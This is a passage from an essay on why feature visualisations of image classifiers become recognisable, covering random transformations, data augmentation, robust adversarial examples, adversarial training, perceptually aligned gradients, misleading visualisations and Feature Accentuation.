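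Ghiasi and colleagues came close to this when they kept the random colours fixed for hundreds of steps on a robust ResNet-50. But the pictures were satisfactory even with a single copy, which involves no averaging over colours, so the result is only weak evidence on whether a fixed average is enough.

If noise returned with a fixed set of shifts, the ascent might need randomness, or it might have found a pattern that scores well at those shifts and badly at others. Increasing the size of an irregular set from perhaps 8 shifts to 512 could help distinguish these explanations. The set should be irregular because shifts spaced four pixels apart, for instance, would do nothing against a pattern that repeats every four pixels, which looks the same at every shift in the set. If the noise faded as the set grew, it would have depended on the gaps between the shifts. If it persisted at 512 shifts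 but disappeared with fresh draws, the randomness itself would have to contribute something that the average does not.

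## Why would a pattern that survives random transformations be recognisable?

The averaged objective F is high for images with a pattern that keeps exciting the unit when the image moves, turns or changes size. An image is recognisable if a person sees an object in it, or at least a familiar texture. Even if F ranks images differently from f, some further fact about networks is needed to explain why the images it ranks highest would be recognisable.

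The usual argument is that the features of objects survive small transformations, while most adversarial patterns don't. An eye still looks like an eye after a shift of five pixels or a tilt of three degrees, so a unit that detects eyes should respond about as strongly. An adversarial pattern may depend on an exact arrangement of pixel values, which the same shift or tilt would disrupt.

Adversarial patterns may start with higher scores than objects. For objects to end up scoring higher, random transformations must lower the scores of adversarial patterns much more than those of objects, just as averaging lowers sharp peaks.

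Earlier experiments cited in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) provide some evidence that ordinary adversarial images often stop fooling a classifier after minor transformations. But Wan and colleagues found that rotating finished adversarial images by 1 degree made them slightly more effective against other networks. All these patterns came from attacks on fixed images and were not selected to survive transformations. Ascent on F searches for patterns that do survive, so the fragility of these patterns is only weak evidence about what it will find.

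### What training on altered photographs contributes

Most image classifiers train on randomly cropped and rescaled photographs, a practice known as data augmentation. Each time a photograph is used, the network receives a different crop but is trained to give the same answer. It therefore learns to respond consistently to a dog at many positions and sizes, which is a more specific reason to expect objects to keep their scores. The network gets no such training on patterns that never occur in photographs.

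The argument that surviving patterns are recognisable is weakest for the fine detail in photographs that helps to tell classes apart. Random crops shift this detail along with the object, so the network could learn to detect both at every position. Rescaling should make the detail harder to detect, because it changes the spacing that a filter has to match. Varying sizes in training may therefore reduce the network's reliance on fine patterns more than varying positions does, though this is only a prediction.

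*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) comes closest to a direct test. It trained small networks on handwritten digits and used their weights to compute the patterns they detect, without gradient ascent. Random shifts of up to about 7 pixels in each direction made the patterns smoother, but the networks still learned smoother versions of overfitted patches, which match accidents of the training pictures. Strong shifts also split one pattern into several copies at different places. Rotation made the patterns broader. Unless training also included noise, neither rotation nor blur stopped the networks from relying on patches near the edge of the picture.

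In these small networks, augmentation changed how rough a pattern looked more than whether it was meaningful. I hesitate to apply this result to the classifiers in the rest of the literature, because the small networks were not convolutional and had to learn each position separately.

*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) tested plain gradient ascent on larger networks, ordinary ResNet-50s trained with data augmentation. The resulting images mostly looked meaningless or still resembled the starting picture. Augmentation in training is therefore evidently not enough to make plain ascent work. At best, it makes the network's response to objects survive transformations better than its response to adversarial patterns, and the ascent must still include transformations to exploit that difference.

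One way to test the training-data argument would be to train the same architecture with and without random crops, then run the same gradient ascents on both networks. If the argument is right, jitter and scaling should help much more on the network trained with crops. I have found no such comparison, and *An approach based on class activation maps* (2025) notes a general shortage of research on how augmentation changes the patterns networks learn from complex data.

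The result would also need careful interpretation, because the two networks in the experiment could detect different things as well as respond to the same things with different consistency. In *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022) analysed a two-layer convolutional network and found that augmentation changes the relative importance of features, making the network more likely to learn some informative but difficult ones.

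### Adversarial patterns that survive

The main counterexample is the work of Athalye and colleagues. They looked for changes to a picture that make a classifier give a chosen wrong answer across a range of transformations. Their objective averages over random transformations, as F does, but also penalises visible changes to the picture.

The transformation ranges were wider than in the 2017 recipe. The transformations scaled photographs by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, rotated them by up to 22.5 degrees in either direction, moved them anywhere within the frame, changed their brightness slightly and added noise. The classifier was InceptionV3, a successor to the network in the 2017 article.

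Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 photographs, each towards a randomly chosen false class, and tested each under 1,000 random transformations. They also altered the surface colours of simulated three-dimensional objects, and 3D-printed two altered objects and photographed them from many angles. The table gives the share of views with each label. The remaining views got some other wrong label.

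| Altered item | Chosen false label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 photographs | 96.4% | 0.9% |
| 200 simulated objects | 83.4% | 1.1% |
| Printed turtle, false label "rifle" | 82% | 2% |
| Printed baseball, false label "espresso" | 59% | 10% |

Under the same transformations, the classifier labelled the unaltered photographs correctly 70% of the time. Its normal accuracy is 78%, so the transformations did not cause all of the errors, but the false labels still survived them at least as well as the true ones.

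Many of the altered pictures look the same to a person as the originals. Others are noticeably different, but Athalye and colleagues report that the original object stays identifiable in every case. The average colour change per pixel was about a hundred times larger for the simulated objects than for the photographs. In general, wider ranges of transformations required larger changes.

The classifier's other wrong answers were often related to the target class. When it did not call the turtle a rifle, its most common answers were "revolver" and "holster", and it often called the baseball "coffee" or "bakery". From nearly every angle, the turtle's pattern apparently activates a group of features that the network associates with guns, while a person sees a turtle.

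So a pattern can survive random transformations without being recognisable. This rules out the simplest version of the argument, that any pattern that survives enough shifts and rotations must be an object.

The experiment does not rule out a weaker version of the claim. Its alterations had to be hard to see, so they could not include a visible rifle. An ascent from random noise has no such restriction, so it can also produce large object features, which may score higher on F than adversarial patterns. Getting a classifier to choose "rifle" is also easier than reaching the highest possible rifle score. The experiment shows that surviving adversarial patterns exist near almost any photograph, but not that they are the best images under F. Wider transformations also required larger alterations, so transformations do make adversarial patterns harder to produce.

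Some of what survives in ordinary visualisations is also specific to one network. Fel and colleagues made class images on FlexiViT with the Fourier basis and ten transformations, then showed them to six other classifiers, which named the intended class for 25% to 61% of the images. For images made with MACO, which fixes the wave strengths but uses only crops and noise, the range was 64% to 96%. Using more kinds of transformation evidently did not make an image more widely recognisable. A person may recognise an image that a classifier does not, but most other networks should recognise an image of a clear, typical dog.

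### Networks that need no transformations

Gradient ascent can produce recognisable images without random shifts and rotations if the network was adversarially trained, so surviving those transformations is not the only way a pattern becomes recognisable. Adversarial training looks for the small change to each training picture that most increases the network's error, and trains the network to give the right answer anyway. The changes are limited only in total size, so they need not resemble a shift or a rotation.

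Engstrom and colleagues ran plain gradient ascent on components of the last layer before the output of such networks, with no transformations, smoothness penalty or Fourier basis. The resulting images contained easily recognisable features. A given component produced the same kind of feature whether the ascent started from noise or from an unrelated photograph, and the same feature appeared in the real photographs that activated it most strongly.

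Engstrom and colleagues also visualised the same layer of an ordinary VGG16 with random jitter and rotation. These images were better than those from plain ascent, but still far less recognisable than those from the adversarially trained network. The comparison is by eye and the architectures differ. But they chose VGG16 because it gave the best pictures among the ordinary modern networks, so the choice should have favoured the transformations.

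Another of their experiments suggests why plain ascent works. They changed one photograph until its activations in that layer matched those of an unrelated photograph. In an ordinary network, an invisible change was enough. In an adversarially trained one, the activations came close only after the picture had changed a great deal, and by then it resembled the second photograph. Adversarial training had stopped many invisible changes from producing a given activation, so ascent was more likely to make a visible one.

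Randomised smoothing, which averages a network's output over pixel noise, gives similar images without adversarial training, as Kaur and colleagues found. Smoothing comes with a guarantee. If the smoothed network gives its top class the probability p₁ and the runner-up p₂, no change to the image smaller than

(σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter its answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on a standard bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.05, the limit is about 0.73. Kaur and colleagues let their images move up to 40 on the same scale, so the guarantee covers only the first fiftieth of the journey and can't by itself explain what appears at the end.

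Jitter gives no such guarantee, since it has no effect on an exactly shift-invariant f.

Kaur and colleagues didn't smooth an ordinarily trained network, so their experiments don't show that averaging over noise makes every network's images recognisable. Their images also often lacked overall coherence. One showed several overlapping solar dishes, much like the repeated ostrich heads that jitter produced.

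### Gradients that stay close to photographs

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers a later explanation that applies to several kinds of robust training. It starts from the idea that photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images, like a thin curved surface. A small step along the surface gives another plausible photograph, perhaps with the dog's head slightly turned, while a step off the surface adds something that photographs don't contain, such as speckle.

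The gradient at a photograph can be split in the same way, into a part g_on along the surface and a part g_off at right angles to it. Add tiny noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. The average squared change in the output is then about

σ²‖g_on‖² + σ²‖g_off‖²

and only the second term comes from noise off the surface. A network that mostly ignores off-surface noise must therefore have a small g_off, and its gradient points towards other plausible photographs. Srinivas and colleagues prove that the two properties are equivalent when the noise is very small.

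Robust training could produce this property because the training pictures all lie on the surface. The network needs some sensitivity to changes along the surface to tell a cat from a dog, but it can lose sensitivity to changes off the surface without becoming less accurate.

Their measurements fit this account. They trained ResNet18 networks on small colour photographs with several robust methods at increasing strengths, and used a second network to estimate the direction of the surface. As the strength increased, the response to off-surface noise fell first, while the response to on-surface noise stayed about the same. The gradients also grew more similar to those of a diffusion model, which has learned what photographs look like. Beyond a moderate strength, the networks began to lose sensitivity to differences along the surface too, and both accuracy and similarity fell.

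Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous explanation of why robust training works this way. But the causal link seems to run in both directions. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained classifiers directly to have gradients that make sense to people, and the classifiers became more robust to adversarial attacks.

For pixel noise, I think this partly points to a common cause behind robust networks and random transformations. Random noise lies almost entirely off the surface, so averaging over it during gradient ascent should weaken some of the same sensitivities that robust training removes from the weights.

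The case for shifts and rotations is weaker. A slightly shifted photograph is still a photograph, so training on shifted photographs mostly teaches the network to be consistent along the surface. That agrees with the poor images that Engstrom and colleagues got from plain ascent on ordinary networks trained with data augmentation. Shifts during an ascent could still help if g_off changes erratically from one shift to the next and averages out, but this would be a different mechanism with a similar result. Measuring how much of the averaged gradient lies off the surface as the number of shifts grows would test this. The theorem also concerns gradients at photographs, so it may not apply to an ascent from noise, which starts far from the surface.

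Adversarial robustness does not fully account for recognisability either. People did little better than chance at recognising the late-layer images of Feather and colleagues. Some changes to training or architecture made the images more recognisable without making the network more robust. How well people recognised a network's images was closely related to how well other networks recognised them, so much of the failure seems to come from properties specific to each network.

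### Recognisable images that mislead

Researchers make these images to learn about the network, but a recognisable image may not accurately show what the unit does. Engstrom and colleagues object that regularisation mixes the researcher's idea of a good picture with the model's own features, making the two hard to separate. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) warns that strong assumptions about natural images create the same problem, because a feature in the picture may come from the assumptions, the network or both.

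Random transformations impose much weaker assumptions about images than a generator trained on photographs does. They can't add a dog's face by themselves, but they can hide some of what a unit responds to. If a unit responds to both fur and a fine pattern that jitter suppresses, the image shows only the fur. Szokalski and Modrzejewski found that the strength of the transformations can also determine the subject of the image.

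Recent pictures generated with CLIP also depend on choices about the objective. Fort and Whitaker found that their pictures tended to spell out the requested content in letters, so they subtracted a term for "Optical Character Recognition" from the objective. For some pictures they also added a term for the look of computer-rendered scenes. The results look more like photographs or artwork, but the written words were informative about what excites CLIP.

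Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) show in *Don't trust your eyes* that a unit's visualisation can be very different from what the unit normally responds to. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that distinguishes photographs from images under optimisation. With the circuit in place, a unit can respond to feathers in photographs while its visualisation shows a doughnut. Replacing the visualisations of the entire last layer in this way reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

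In a second demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues gave all 512 units in a layer of ResNet-50 nearly identical visualisations without changing the network's accuracy. This method needs no detector because optimised images usually activate units far more than any photograph does. An added component can therefore stay inactive for photographs and dominate the unit's response only at activations above the range they produce. Transformations lower the activations of optimised images, but evidently not enough to prevent this, since the demonstration used the standard 2017 visualisation method.

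Nobody expects ordinary training to build such a circuit, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified InceptionV1. In each layer, they correlated the activations for a class's optimised images with those for photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means as similar as photographs of two different classes. The optimised images scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network, and the similarity rose only in the last third.

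Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images. Their result is good evidence that the network processes the visualisations by an unusual route. Unnatural colours and repeated parts could explain some of the difference in the early layers. Geirhos and colleagues accept that low-level features may differ, but they also found the mismatch in layers that supposedly respond to parts of objects. They didn't test images made without transformations, so their result doesn't show whether the transformations brought the activations closer to natural ones or made no difference.

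Geirhos and colleagues also prove a more general limit. Suppose a researcher knows a unit's highest and lowest activations and the two images that produce them, and wants to predict its activation for any other image. Guessing the midpoint is never wrong by more than half the range. No other rule can guarantee a smaller error, even if the researcher knows that the function is a neural network, because many different functions share the same two extremes.

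This is a worst-case result, and a trained unit may behave much more regularly than the worst function with the same maximum. But it means that we need some further assumption to infer anything about how the unit responds to ordinary photographs from a picture of its maximum, even if that picture is perfect and recognisable.

### Starting from a photograph

*Feature Accentuation* responds to the finding about unusual routes by repeating the comparison of activations with its own images, which start from photographs. Conventional visualisations again matched photographs poorly. In their activations, the accentuated images were on average closer to photographs of the class than those photographs were to one another. The paper calls these images "super-natural".

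This shows that gradient ascent on an ordinary network can produce images that the network processes much as it does photographs. But it doesn't vindicate random transformations, because the result seems to come mostly from the penalty for departing from the original photograph's activations. Without that penalty, the results drifted back towards something like conventional visualisations. The penalty also directly rewards similar activations in one layer, which makes a good score in the early layers less surprising. A very strong penalty kept the early layers natural but gave poor scores in the later ones.

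Natural processing doesn't show that an image is faithful either. The paper accentuated the classes that a photograph of an iguana excited least, including "school bus", which changed the picture a great deal. A viewer might wrongly think that the network had found something like a bus in the iguana. To prevent this mistake, the paper adds a mask that shows only the regions that mattered to the feature in the original photograph.

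A more practical test is whether the images help people predict what a unit will do. Fel and colleagues found no significant benefit from the 2017 recipe, and *Feature Accentuation* cites earlier studies in which photographs that strongly excite a unit helped people more than conventional visualisations did. In the paper's own experiment, people chose which of two similar photographs excited a feature more. They were right 50.3% of the time without any explanation, 55.9% after seeing the photographs that excited the feature most, and 58.4% after seeing accentuated images. The paper reports a significant advantage for accentuation on average across features (p = 0.021), but accentuated images beat real photographs by only 2.5 percentage points, about half the standard error of either score.
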